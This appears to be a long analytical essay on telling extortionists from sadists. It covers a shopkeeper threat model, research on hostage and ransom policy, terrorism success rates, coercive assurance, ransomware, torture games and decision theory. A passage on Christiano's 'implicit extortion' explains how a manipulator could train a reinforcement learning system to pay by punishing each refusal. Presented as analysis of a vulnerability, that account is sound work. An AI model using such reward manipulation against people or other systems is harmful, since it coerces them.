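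Sadists may not keep their word, so let a be the chance that a paid sadist refrains. (This is not the weight a in the earlier formula for ill will.) Paying everyone then costs 30 plus 100s(1 − a), because some of the sadists take the money and light the fire anyway. Refusing everyone still costs 100s, so refusing costs less when sa is below 0.3. If half of the harmers are sadists and half of those keep their word, sa is 0.25 and she should refuse, though she should pay if all of them do. If fewer than three in ten sadists keep their word, she should refuse even if every harmer is a sadist.

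The extortionists may also fail to foresee that she will refuse. Suppose each foresees it with probability r, and those who fail to foresee it have committed themselves to carrying out their threats. Her loss from refusing everyone is now 100s from the sadists plus 100(1 − s)(1 − r) from the mistaken extortionists. With a back at 1, refusing is better than conceding only if r is above 0.7/(1 − s).

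| Share of sadists | Refusal wins if the chance that extortionists foresee it is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 or more | Never |

At s = 0.1, refusing everyone looked three times as good as paying everyone. But if even a quarter of the extortionists hadn't heard about her policy, she would do better to pay. Her policy has to be this widely known only because the extortionists who haven't heard of it still set the fire when she refuses. If they had made no commitment and went home instead, their ignorance wouldn't harm her.

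### Paying a sadist too much

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of sadists, which is safe only if she doesn't overpay them. A sadist with a v of 20 who gets 30 from her is 10 better off than if he had burned the shop. He would rather meet her than a shopkeeper who refuses, and he would accept up to 10 worth of trouble to find her.

Payment can also attract sadists who would otherwise have stayed at home. Suppose a man would have to spend 25 to travel to her town. A fire worth 20 to him doesn't justify the trip, but a payment of 30 does. Once he arrives, he would burn the shop if she refused to pay, because he has already spent the 25. But he came only because he expected money, so a known policy of refusal would have kept him away, just as it would an extortionist.

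If she pays him 20, or a penny more, he has almost no reason to prefer her shop to any other, and the man with the long journey stays at home. She would be compensating the sadist for giving up the fire without rewarding him for finding someone to threaten. But she would have to know his v to do this, and he has every reason to say that it's 90.

The car bomber who chooses among 100 cars poses the same problem on a larger scale. Anything he gets above his v makes the one owner who pays a more attractive target than the other 99.

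### Who is watching

When a target expects further demands, conceding costs more than the sum demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to make threats. Suppose that each time the shopkeeper pays, there is an even chance of another demand for 30, and that she keeps paying. Her expected loss is then 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, or 60 in all, and the critical risk doubles to 0.6. If the chance of another demand were 0.7, she would expect to lose 100 by paying, so she would gain nothing even if refusing were certain to bring the fire.

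The harmer may also have an audience. Suppose five neighboring shopkeepers are waiting to see what happens, and a fire would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay the extortionist 30. The fire would cost him 10 and bring him an expected 15 in extra payments, so he lights it, just as the sadist would. If all five neighbors would refuse whatever he did, he would gain nothing from the fire, but the sadist would enjoy it just as much with no one watching.

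Armstrong uses audiences to separate extortion from brinkmanship in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. An extortionist says, roughly, that he will hurt you unless you give him something. Someone practicing brinkmanship says he will wreck a deal you are making together unless you offer him something. Both may be willing to take a loss to carry out the threat, but Armstrong thinks extortion is much more powerful because the default is different. A shopkeeper can buy her stock elsewhere if a supplier is known for wrecking deals, but she can't escape an arsonist by refusing to do business with him.

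The value of a reputation depends on how many people can make threats and how many can receive them. *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* uses the Cold War as an example with one of each. Neither superpower had another rival of comparable power, so neither had much need to convince anyone else that its threats were credible. Armstrong also observes that "we don't negotiate with terrorists" seems to have served governments pretty well. This is probably because many groups might threaten a government and can learn from how it treats any one of them, while each group has only a few governments to extort.

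A harmer who carries out a threat in public may gain authority, as a mafia might, but he also shows everyone else that he is a bad person to deal with. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively holds that the effect on his reputation is bad in most cases. Competition doesn't help extortionists either. If several threatened the same target, each with a worse threat than the last, she couldn't satisfy them all and would have more reason to refuse everyone. If a single harmer threatens ten shopkeepers at once, each can hope that the others will pay, and none wants to pay if he will burn the whole street anyway because somebody else refused.

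A sadist gains nothing from an audience, but paying him in front of one can still hurt the target. If extortionists see her pay, they learn that she pays people who seem to want the harm itself. She may do better to pay him secretly, if she can keep the payment secret. However, extortionists may start to suspect secret payments even where there were none.

### Governments that refuse to negotiate

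Hostage-taking is the best-studied test of such policies. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage takers. In their model, as Sandler and Arce describe it, the government first decides how much to spend on guards and other protection, which determines the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain from it. If they succeed in taking hostages, the government may or may not concede.

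Write θ for the chance that the attempt fails and c for the chance that the government gives in once the terrorists have hostages. Let F be what a failed attempt is worth to the terrorists, W what a concession is worth, and N what they get from holding hostages when the government refuses. They attack if

θF + (1 − θ)[cW + (1 − c)N] > 0

Suppose W is 30, N is −10 and F is −20. Without guards, the terrorists attack if they think the chance of a concession is above one in four. If guards stop half of all attempts, the terrorists attack only if they think that chance is above three in four. Guards can therefore deter an attack even when the terrorists partly doubt the government's promise not to concede.

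N plays nearly the same role here as v does at the counter. If publicity raises N from −10 to +20, the terrorists will attack even if they are certain the government won't give in, unless guards stop at least half of the attempts. If they also welcome failure, because it advertises their cause or makes martyrs of them, F is positive too, and they will attack however much the government spends.

Lapan and Sandler found that a policy of refusing to concede to terrorists depends on four conditions. Terrorists must believe the government's pledge to refuse, information must be complete, terrorists must gain only from concessions, and the government must spend enough on protection to stop them from taking hostages. Sandler and Arce think all four are doubtful in practice.

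The pledge not to give in is hard to keep because the government doesn't know in advance whom the terrorists will take. If they capture someone important enough, refusing may do more harm than giving in, and the government will then regret the pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986. Israel, which also had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists took hostage at Maalot in 1974. Lapan and Sandler also considered the damage to a government's reputation when it deals with terrorists repeatedly. Sandler and Arce suggest that it would take something like a constitutional amendment to remove a government's freedom to give in.

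### Whether refusing deters kidnappers

The American no-concessions policy began as a response to one kidnapping, not as a calculation about deterrence. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces it to March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert F. Kennedy's assassin. In answer to a question at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the kidnappers murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer became general policy.

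Terrorists have gone on kidnapping Americans ever since. Jenkins cites a database that lists 356 between 1970 and 2016, an average of about eight a year, with no clear pattern after 1973. He gives several reasons why the policy might not deter kidnappers. Some have never heard of it. Some don't believe it and think real rescues were disguised payments. Others don't care, because they want money and the American government doesn't forbid families or employers to pay it.

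The first two reasons lower r. They also show why kidnappers may not learn much from a government's record of refusing, since a rescue and a secret payment can look the same to outsiders. Because families and employers pay, the real policy toward American hostages was never to refuse everyone.

Many kidnappers also gain something even when their demands are refused. Jenkins mentions publicity and protection from air strikes, and says some kidnappers make demands they know the government will reject so that they can murder the hostages and blame the government. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and usually demand a ransom later as a "Plan B." The Islamic State (ISIS) held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before demanding ransoms for them. Refusal can therefore fail even against captors who are not sadists,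 because holding or killing a hostage is useful to them in other ways.

The strongest evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they grant concessions, using a statistical model in which the kidnapping rate could change over time. Terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013.

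By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens become hostages. The United States and Britain refuse to make concessions, while France has often paid. Since 2001, terrorists, militants and pirates had taken 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

These totals are weak evidence about deterrence because they don't account for how many citizens of each country were living or traveling in dangerous places, or how much more publicity a kidnapper gets from taking an American. Todd Sandler, one of the economists behind the 2016 estimates, says in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016) that "Americans are going to be the No. 1 target no matter what we do," but he thinks there would be even more kidnappings if the United States paid ransoms.

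Jenkins found little evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers, but thinks there is somewhat better evidence that paying encourages them. Paying can have more effect than refusing if kidnappers hear about large payments quickly but are slow to notice, or to believe, that a government has stopped paying.

Suppose the 2001 to 2013 estimates give the difference between always paying and always refusing. If paying produces 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, then between 53 and 61 percent of the kidnappings under a policy of paying would have happened anyway. That share corresponds to s and is well above 0.3, so a government for which a ransom was only 30 percent as bad as the likely result of refusing should pay. This is a very rough use of the estimates, which measure the effect of past successes, not of a complete change of policy. Still, it suggests that Brandt and colleagues could be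 right that paying encourages kidnapping without having shown that refusal is the better policy, since that also depends on how bad each outcome is.

### What refusal costs the hostages

Refusing to pay a ransom is dangerous for people who are already hostages. New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. Of the 90 Western hostages murdered by their captors between 2001 and 2016, 41 were American and 14 were British. Mullen (2015), in *Terrorist Kidnappings for Ransom*, finds that paying makes captors significantly less likely to kill a hostage.

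Part of the difference probably comes from the captors' feelings about the hostages' countries. A group that hates Americans may value killing one more than killing an Austrian, so the ransom for an American would have to be higher, or might not work at all. *Four Myths About Ransoms* reports that the kidnappers of the journalist James Foley, whom ISIS murdered in 2014, demanded 100 million euros, and says they were probably not very interested in the money.

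France's move toward refusing ransoms in 2010 might have provided a better test, but France also attempted more rescues and didn't stop paying altogether. Deaths of French hostages rose, with 12 of the 16 in New America's data coming after the change. At least five of those 12 followed or accompanied actual or threatened raids.

Ransoms can hurt people outside the bargain. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* discusses research on payments to JNIM, a jihadist group in West Africa. On two occasions, the number or intensity of the group's attacks rose within 90 days of a payment. Two cases are limited evidence, and the researchers say their findings may not apply elsewhere. Still, a government has to consider the risk of such attacks when deciding whether to pay, even if the hostage's family doesn't.

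### Bans and arrests

A government can try to stop private payments by making them illegal, as old English law did with tribute to pirates. Italy and Colombia banned ransoms for a time, and Jenkins reports little apparent effect. He points out that a ban may drive negotiations underground, and that few people would want to prosecute parents for trying to save their child. A ban won't convince kidnappers that they will get nothing if they know families will pay anyway.

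Refusal by one target can also send kidnappers to another. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas there started to kidnap corporate executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In neighboring Uruguay, the Tupamaro guerrillas had to rob about 30 banks to raise $1 million, which Argentine guerrillas could get from a single kidnapping. The Argentine government might have seen its policy as a success, since the kidnappers had turned away from its officials.

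What happened to the kidnappers afterward seems to have mattered most. In the countries that Jenkins and colleagues at RAND studied in the 1970s, kidnappings fell when the authorities broke up the groups responsible, whatever they had said about concessions. In Argentina they did this through a brutal campaign against all opposition to the military regime, a method Jenkins doesn't recommend. The prospect of prison makes both kidnapping for money and killing for pleasure less attractive, although it may do little to deter a captor who wants to be a martyr.

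Paying a ransom can be safer when the police can still catch and punish the kidnapper afterward. American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, often with the FBI's help, yet kidnapping is rare in the United States, though the reasoning behind a policy of refusal implies it should be common. Jenkins attributes its rarity to the high chance that kidnappers will be caught and severely punished.

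## How targets judge motive and whether the harm will stop

The shopkeeper can't see the man's v, so she has to judge his motive from what he says and does. Extortionists and sadists tend to behave differently, but any sign she uses to tell them apart can mislead her.

### Reading the man at the counter

An extortionist usually has to say what he wants, since his target can't give in to a demand she hasn't heard. *The Diplomacy of Violence* quotes the instructions that the Persians gave their ambassadors when they wanted some Ionian cities to desert their allies. The ambassadors were first to promise that nobody would burn the cities' houses or temples. They were to describe the slavery and castration that would follow defeat only if the cities insisted on fighting. A demand this specific, with a promise attached, suggests that the harmer cares about the answer. But demands are easy to make,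 and the sadist at the counter makes the same one as the extortionist. Some kidnappers also make demands that they expect a government to reject.

Harm that rises and falls with what the target does is better evidence of motive. *The Diplomacy of Violence* mentions the "come-along" holds of unarmed combat, which hurt a prisoner when he resists and stop hurting when he walks. He learns within seconds what the other man wants. The sign is less reliable when the harmer can't see whether his target has complied, because he will then hurt her at the wrong times and seem to have no reason. A sadist may also pause when she obeys, to give her hope that he can then take away.

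Targets can also consider what the harm costs the harmer. If a man spends 40 to burn a stranger's shop and nobody is paying him, he must expect something worth at least 40 to him from the fire. He might enjoy it, want to frighten the next five shopkeepers, or want to avoid a penalty he arranged to make his threat believable. If the fire costs him little, the target learns even less, because a little ill will is enough to explain it.

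Secrecy suggests sadism or rivalry, because an extortionist gains nothing from a fire that his target thinks was an accident. But the target has to consider whether the arsonist is hiding from her or only from the police. Any arsonist has a reason to hide from the police, and an extortionist needs only his targets to know who did it.

She cares most about whether the man leaves the shop alone after she pays, but she learns this too late to help her decide on the first payment. His restraint also doesn't prove that he doesn't enjoy setting fires. A sadist will leave the shop alone if he has put up a bond or hopes to collect another 30 next month.

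Great cruelty isn't a dependable sign of sadism. During the Mexican War, the American general Winfield Scott shelled Vera Cruz for 48 hours and then refused to let women and children leave. He was counting on their suffering to make the city surrender. A harmer's past also may not show whether surrender will stop the harm. According to *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Genghis Khan at first believed he had to kill the people he conquered to keep himself safe. He later discovered how much he could gain by threatening captives, and marched them in front of his army so that they would be the first victims of any resistance. A city that knew only his early campaigns might have thought surrender was useless.

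### When the harm continues

Suppose the shopkeeper pays 30 and her stock burns anyway. She had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the man was a sadist and an 80 percent chance that he was an extortionist. She believes that a sadist would burn the stock after payment 90 percent of the time. An extortionist wouldn't want to, but his friends might do it without asking him, or the message that she had paid might not arrive, so she gives him a 10 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a sadist is now

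(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent

The answer depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If the extortionist's friends are unruly and the figure is 30 percent, the same fire raises the probability of sadism to only 43 percent.

She restocks, and the man asks for another 30. Assume that if she refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that either kind of harmer will burn the stock. Paying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a fire by more than 30 percentage points.

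| | Extortionist's stock fires after payment: 10% | Extortionist's stock fires after payment: 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is a sadist, before the fire | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that he is a sadist, after the fire | 69% | 43% |
| Reduction in risk from paying again | 25 points | 34 points |
| Should she pay 30 again? | No | Yes |

She should keep paying the man with the less reliable friends only because the fire is weaker evidence against him. Her first payment was still a worse bargain than it would have been with a more reliable extortionist.

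A second fire after a second payment would raise the probability of sadism to 95 percent in the left column and 69 percent in the right. That calculation assumes the two fires are independent, which they may not be. If one of the man's friends hates her, that friend could have set both fires, and she would learn little more from the second about the man she is paying, though it would still be a good reason to stop paying him.

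### Extortion without a demand

Paul Christiano's *Implicit extortion* describes coercion that, unlike the cases so far, can work without a stated demand. The manipulator does some damage whenever the target fails to act as he wishes, and a target who learns by trial and error eventually complies.

In the most blatant version, the manipulator requests $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day when he isn't paid. A person would recognize this as extortion, but a reinforcement learning program, which adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it receives, might learn to pay. The method is harder to detect if the manipulator asks for nothing and runs a smear campaign each time a company changes its product. The company may then conclude that its customers dislike change.

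Christiano's figures show that this can be profitable even when the damage is expensive to inflict. Suppose each attack costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150, and a target who has learned to pay still tries refusing one time in ten. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects nine payments of $100 and spends $500 on one attack, leaving a profit of $400. He makes money as long as the target refuses less than one time in six.

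The early stages are harder for the extortionist, because he has to keep attacking a target that hasn't yet learned to pay. Christiano suggests that the extortionist could begin with rewards, perhaps by sending the target $20 for every $10 it sends him. Once the target pays regularly, he can shrink the rewards and introduce the punishments.

A target can easily mistake implicit extortion for sadism. If someone breaks the shopkeeper's window on certain nights and never leaves a note, she may conclude that he likes breaking windows. She might then notice that it happens only when she stocks a particular brand of soap. She can test this by varying whether she stocks it, but each test may lead to another broken window, and a few random breakages could produce the same pattern.

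The soap also creates a problem for a policy of refusal. A shopkeeper who never gives in to extortion will still drop the brand if she believes it brings bad luck. Christiano thinks vindictiveness gives people some protection, but that they remain vulnerable. He gives the example of a social network that subtly punishes users for staying away.

To apply Yudkowsky's test for extortion, the shopkeeper would have to know whether the man would keep breaking her windows if he were sure she would never change her stock. She can learn this only slowly from her own experiments.

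### Extreme violence and extreme aims

Targets also infer a harmer's motive from the kind of harm he does. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, argues that this is why terrorists so seldom get their way. When a group attacks civilians, the government concludes that the group wants to destroy the country or its values, even if it has demanded much less, and so sees little point in giving up territory.

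Abrahms draws on the psychologist Edward Jones, who found that observers tend to infer a person's objective from the consequences of his actions. By this reasoning, people who see a bomb kill civilians will conclude that killing was the goal, so they will mistake an extortionist for a sadist. Abrahms applies the idea to Russia's response to the 1999 apartment bombings, the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Israel's response to the first Palestinian intifada.

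Abrahms checked whether the 28 groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 had achieved their 42 stated objectives. They had achieved three, or 7 percent. Hezbollah drove peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and the Israelis out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers partly succeeded in establishing a Tamil state. Economic sanctions, which few people think are very effective, had a success rate of 34 percent in the study that Abrahms considers most authoritative. The sample leaves out campaigns for money or the release of prisoners, so the results are not evidence about ransoms.

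| Group's main targets | Objectives | Full or partial success | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Military | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The zero success rate for groups that mainly attacked civilians depends on a contestable coding choice. Abrahms counts a "limited success" as neither a success nor a failure, and three of the four limited successes went to such groups (al-Qaeda, Hamas and Islamic Jihad). If all four counted as successes, the overall rate would be 17 percent. In other ways the coding makes terrorism look more effective, since it credits terrorism with every success, whatever else may have contributed.

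The political scientist Robert Pape linked six of eleven suicide terrorism campaigns to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, though the number of Israeli settlers was growing rapidly. Much of this dispute is about whether to measure a concession against what the group demanded or against what it had before. An extortionist who asks for 100 and gets 20 may be quite satisfied. Abrahms (2012) recounts how opinion has swung back and forth. Political scientists around 2000 believed that terrorism often wins major concessions, but several later studies found that it doesn't.

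Abrahms used an official list to avoid picking famous victories, but every group on it was still active in 2001. The sample therefore also leaves out any group that won and disbanded before then. *The Diplomacy of Violence* gives a possible example in the Jewish groups in Palestine in the late 1940s, which couldn't expel the British by force but eventually influenced British decisions through terrorism.

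The effect of the choice of target is also hard to separate from the effect of the size of the demand. All three successes were territorial, but only eight of the 42 objectives were. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their three territorial objectives, while groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three of their five. If the choice of target made no difference, all three successes would still fall among those five about 18 percent of the time. Two of the successes were Hezbollah's, so they aren't really independent.

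Abrahms's data suggest, too, that attacks on civilians are poor evidence of extreme aims. Of the 25 objectives classed as "maximalist", meaning that the group wanted to transform a country's political system or destroy the country, 72 percent belonged to groups that mainly attacked civilians. So did 59 percent of the other 17. A government that thought extreme aims as likely as not should therefore raise its estimate only to about 55 percent on learning that a group mainly attacks civilians. Governments may well infer much more than that, as Abrahms believes, but then they are misreading the sign. (They will often be right anyway, because most of the objectives really were maximalist.)

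In later work Abrahms described a "credibility paradox", in which escalation makes a harmer's threats more believable but his promises of restraint less so, because people confuse extreme means with extreme ends. Cebul and colleagues object that, on this account, a harmer cannot make his threats more credible without making his promises less credible. They also think a target can have good reasons to doubt such promises without confusing means with ends.

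### Captors who want to be heard

Police negotiators distinguish between instrumental and expressive behavior. An instrumental captor holds people to get something, such as money or a way out of the building. An expressive captor is acting out anger, grief or despair, and may not want anything the police could give him. A man who barricades himself in a house with his former wife may be holding her because he is angry with her, not to bargain. If so, offering him a car won't help much. Negotiators try instead to slow things down, listen, and let him talk until he is calmer.

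An expressive captor isn't necessarily a sadist. He may mostly want to be heard, and his wish to hurt someone may fade in a few hours. His v can then fall from positive to negative without any payment, which would make delay better than a concession. Delay is less promising against a captor who enjoys the siege.

A robber who planned to trade his hostages for a getaway car may panic when the police surround the bank, so a negotiator's classification of him could be correct at noon and wrong by evening. Classifying a captor is most useful for choosing what to try next. It does not guarantee that a captor who has made a sensible demand will keep a bargain.

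### The assurance dilemma

Pauly argues that coercers face an assurance dilemma, because actions that make their threats more believable also make it harder to believe that they will spare a target who complies. Suppose the man at the counter comes back with four armed friends. The chance of a fire if the shopkeeper refuses rises from 60 to 90 percent. But the friends are hard to control, so the chance of a fire after she pays rises from 10 to 50 percent. Paying used to lower her risk by 50 percentage points and now lowers it by only 40, so the most she should pay has fallen from 50 to 40, even though the threat is more believable.

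This might help to explain why powerful states are bad at coercion. Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. He also finds that US National Security Strategy documents contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances. That ratio is a rough measure, since diplomats may give assurances in private. The low success rates could also mean that states mostly threaten opponents who are unlikely to give in.

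More usefully, Pauly explains that a harmer who doesn't enjoy causing harm might still punish someone who has complied, because he may want to make an impression on others. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after securing their release. Pauly thinks Kissinger wanted to teach a lesson to anyone else who might take Americans hostage.

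A harmer may also have several demands and only one punishment. South Africa's leaders didn't expect giving up nuclear weapons to bring relief from sanctions, because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue. Pauly thinks a harmer in this position should attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target can escape part of the pain by meeting one demand.

Sometimes a coercer promises to stop the harm but can't control everyone able to inflict it. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry surrendered to the French on agreed terms. France's Native allies, who had traveled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and thought the terms cheated them of it, attacked the retreating column. A coercer can reduce this danger by including his allies in the bargain or showing that he can restrain them.

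A concession can also reveal something that makes the harmer angrier. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but it disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew about its past. By the end of the 1990s, its leaders had concluded that nothing they did would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose to do without the inspectors. Pauly recommends that coercers address this problem by showing the target what they already know, as the United States and Britain did with Libya before it gave up its nuclear program in 2003.

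None of these harmers needs to be a sadist, so the shopkeeper was right to ask why an extortionist might burn stock before she took a fire as evidence of the harmer's motive. Libya also shows that an assurance may not last. Pauly thinks assurances were critical to closing the deal, but eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi.

A severe enough threat can still work when assurance is weak. Iran cut back its nuclear weapons program in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, though nobody had tried to offer it assurances. Pauly notes that the concession was only partial, and that Iran moved to activities it could more easily deny.

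### A reputation for restraint

Cebul and colleagues tested whether strength damages assurance. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise the president in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China would pressure US forces in the East China Sea.

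The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had since pressed for more. Participants then rated how likely China was to act against US forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose a response, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

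| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its bargain with Vietnam | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

The two belief scales have five points and the resistance scale has four. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as the theory predicts. This assurance dilemma didn't make power counterproductive in the experiment, because the effect on the threat was about twice as large and a stronger China still met less resistance overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that greater power could be counterproductive in a crisis where the target already believes the threat, because it would add little to the threat's credibility while still weakening the assurance.

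A harmer's record of keeping bargains made the assurance more believable without making the threat noticeably less believable. It also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. This suggests that a harmer who wants people to give in can build a reputation for restraint without seeming less willing to carry out his threats.

These effects are statistically significant but small. China's record with Vietnam alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in how much people believed its assurance. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and the question about assurance was whether China would contest the American presence "at a later date." It therefore measured fear of further pressure, which is as much a reason to distrust a greedy state as a cruel one.

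People can distrust a strong harmer's promises for different reasons. The political scientist Todd Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness and so discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is enough. If the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does now, it gains nothing by conceding. A target with this second motive would hold out only if it thought the harmer was sure to return, while the chance that he might would be enough for one building a reputation.

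### Ransoms that buy nothing

Kidnappers who live on ransoms need families to believe that payment brings people home, so even a cruel gang has a reason to release captives whose families have paid. Suppose killing such a captive would be worth 20 to the gang, but it expects to kidnap five more people and ask 30 for each. If the killing made each later family 20 percentage points less likely to pay, the gang would lose an expected 30 in ransoms, so it would do better to let the captive go.

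A gang's reputation for freeing captives after payment is separate from its reputation for carrying out threats. Cebul and colleagues point out that a state can be caught bluffing and still keep every agreement it makes. Similarly, a gang that often fails to carry out its threats but always frees people after payment gives families a reason to haggle and, if haggling fails, a reason to pay. Families can rely less on this reputation when the gang expects the kidnapping to be its last, or when nobody can tell which gang is holding the captive.

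Ransomware relies on the same trust. Criminals encrypt a victim's files and offer to sell the key. The victim can first ask them to decrypt a sample file, much as a family asks for proof that a captive is alive, but this shows only that they can restore the data. Even if they hand over the key as promised, it may work badly. If the files are worth 100 and the key restores 60 percent of their value, the victim shouldn't pay more than 60 for it. A promise to delete stolen copies is worse, because the victim can never check that no copy is left.

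NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, looked like ordinary ransomware and asked for $300 in bitcoin. But the identification code it showed each victim was random, so its makers could not have used it to work out a decryption key. Nobody could restore the files, even if the victim paid. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

NotPetya's ransom note demanded $300, a specific and modest sum that would usually suggest an extortionist, but paying couldn't change what happened to the files. Its makers weren't necessarily sadists, though. Disrupting Ukraine may have been useful to them, in which case the attack was closer to brute force disguised as coercion, like the negotiations Japan continued in 1941 before attacking Pearl Harbor. Their motive didn't matter to a victim deciding whether to pay, because payment was useless either way. Fake ransom notes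 do hurt real extortionists, because people who suspect a note is fake are less likely to pay.

### The torturer and his prisoner

A tortured prisoner has to judge her torturer's motive while he is hurting her, and she may be able to learn it only by letting him continue. Wantchekon and Healy's *The Game of Torture* (1999) models this as a game between a state, a torturer and a victim with incomplete information about each other. A weak victim may hold out for a while to find out whether the torturer is "sensitive" or "sadistic", but a sensitive torturer may also hurt her for a while to find out how well she can resist.

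A simpler example shows why motive matters. Suppose a prisoner faces at most two sessions of torture. Each session would do her 100 units of harm, and talking would do her 60 because it would betray her friends. A soft torturer gives up before the first session if she stays silent. One who only wants information continues until she talks and then stops. A sadist carries out both sessions whether or not she talks. The prisoner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the torturer is soft and considers two possibilities for the remaining 40 percent.

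| Prisoner's plan | 30% want information, 10% are sadists | 10% want information, 30% are sadists |
|---|---|---|
| Talk at once | 80 | 120 |
| Hold out for one session, then talk | 74 | 94 |
| Never talk | 80 | 80 |

The figures are her expected losses. If most of the torturers who would continue want information, she does best to hold out for one session and then talk, but if most of them are sadists, she should never talk. If she knew she was facing a sadist, talking would raise her loss from 200 to 260, because she would betray her friends and still suffer both sessions.

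The state's purpose can make the torturer's own character irrelevant. *The Game of Torture* finds that when a state uses torture to intimidate its political opponents, all types of torturers behave sadistically, and torture becomes more widespread and more cruel. The prisoner's answers then matter little, because the state is using her pain to frighten other people. Even if her torturer dislikes his work, she has little assurance that answering will make him stop.

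Political scientists disagree about how much such models can establish. Howes (2012), in *Torture Is Not a Game*, criticizes John Schiemann for proposing to use game theory to settle whether torture is an effective way to get information. Wantchekon and Healy's result about motive is more modest, but it too depends on victims being able to weigh probabilities while someone is hurting them.

Wantchekon and Healy conclude that the only effective solution is a "culture" of individual resistance. If torturers expected everyone to stay silent, those who torture for information would have little reason to start. But the first prisoners to resist would suffer the most, and their silence wouldn't discourage a sadist.

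## What decision theories say about refusing

A policy of refusing keeps extortionists away only if they expect the shopkeeper to stick to it. Suppose one comes anyway, and has committed himself to burning her stock unless she pays. Paying would cost her 30 and refusing would cost her 100. It's too late to keep him away, so it is hard to see why she should still refuse. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should, mostly because they disagree about what else she should imagine being different if she chose differently.

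### Four ways to choose

Someone who follows causal decision theory compares the effects of her possible acts. She holds fixed everything her act can't affect, including what other people have already done or predicted. Someone who follows evidential decision theory asks how good the news would be if she learned she had chosen each act. She may therefore consider what her choice indicates about facts she can't affect.

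Functional decision theory, a newer theory, starts from the fact that people can sometimes work out in advance how someone else will decide (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). If a predictor has reasoned correctly about an agent, his prediction matches her decision for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. So when she imagines deciding differently, she should imagine that he predicted differently too.

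Updateless decision theory leads to similar conclusions. Its followers stick to the policy they would have wanted before they knew what situation they would face. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state their own theory in terms of policies, though they say this makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Evidential and functional reasoners take only the closed box, and they usually get the million.

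### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to a blackmailer who knows a secret that would cost him and his target $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that will publish the secret unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He is a perfect predictor, and he starts the program, which he can't then stop, only if he predicts that the target will pay. In the terms used earlier, his v is −$1,000,000 and the program is his commitment.

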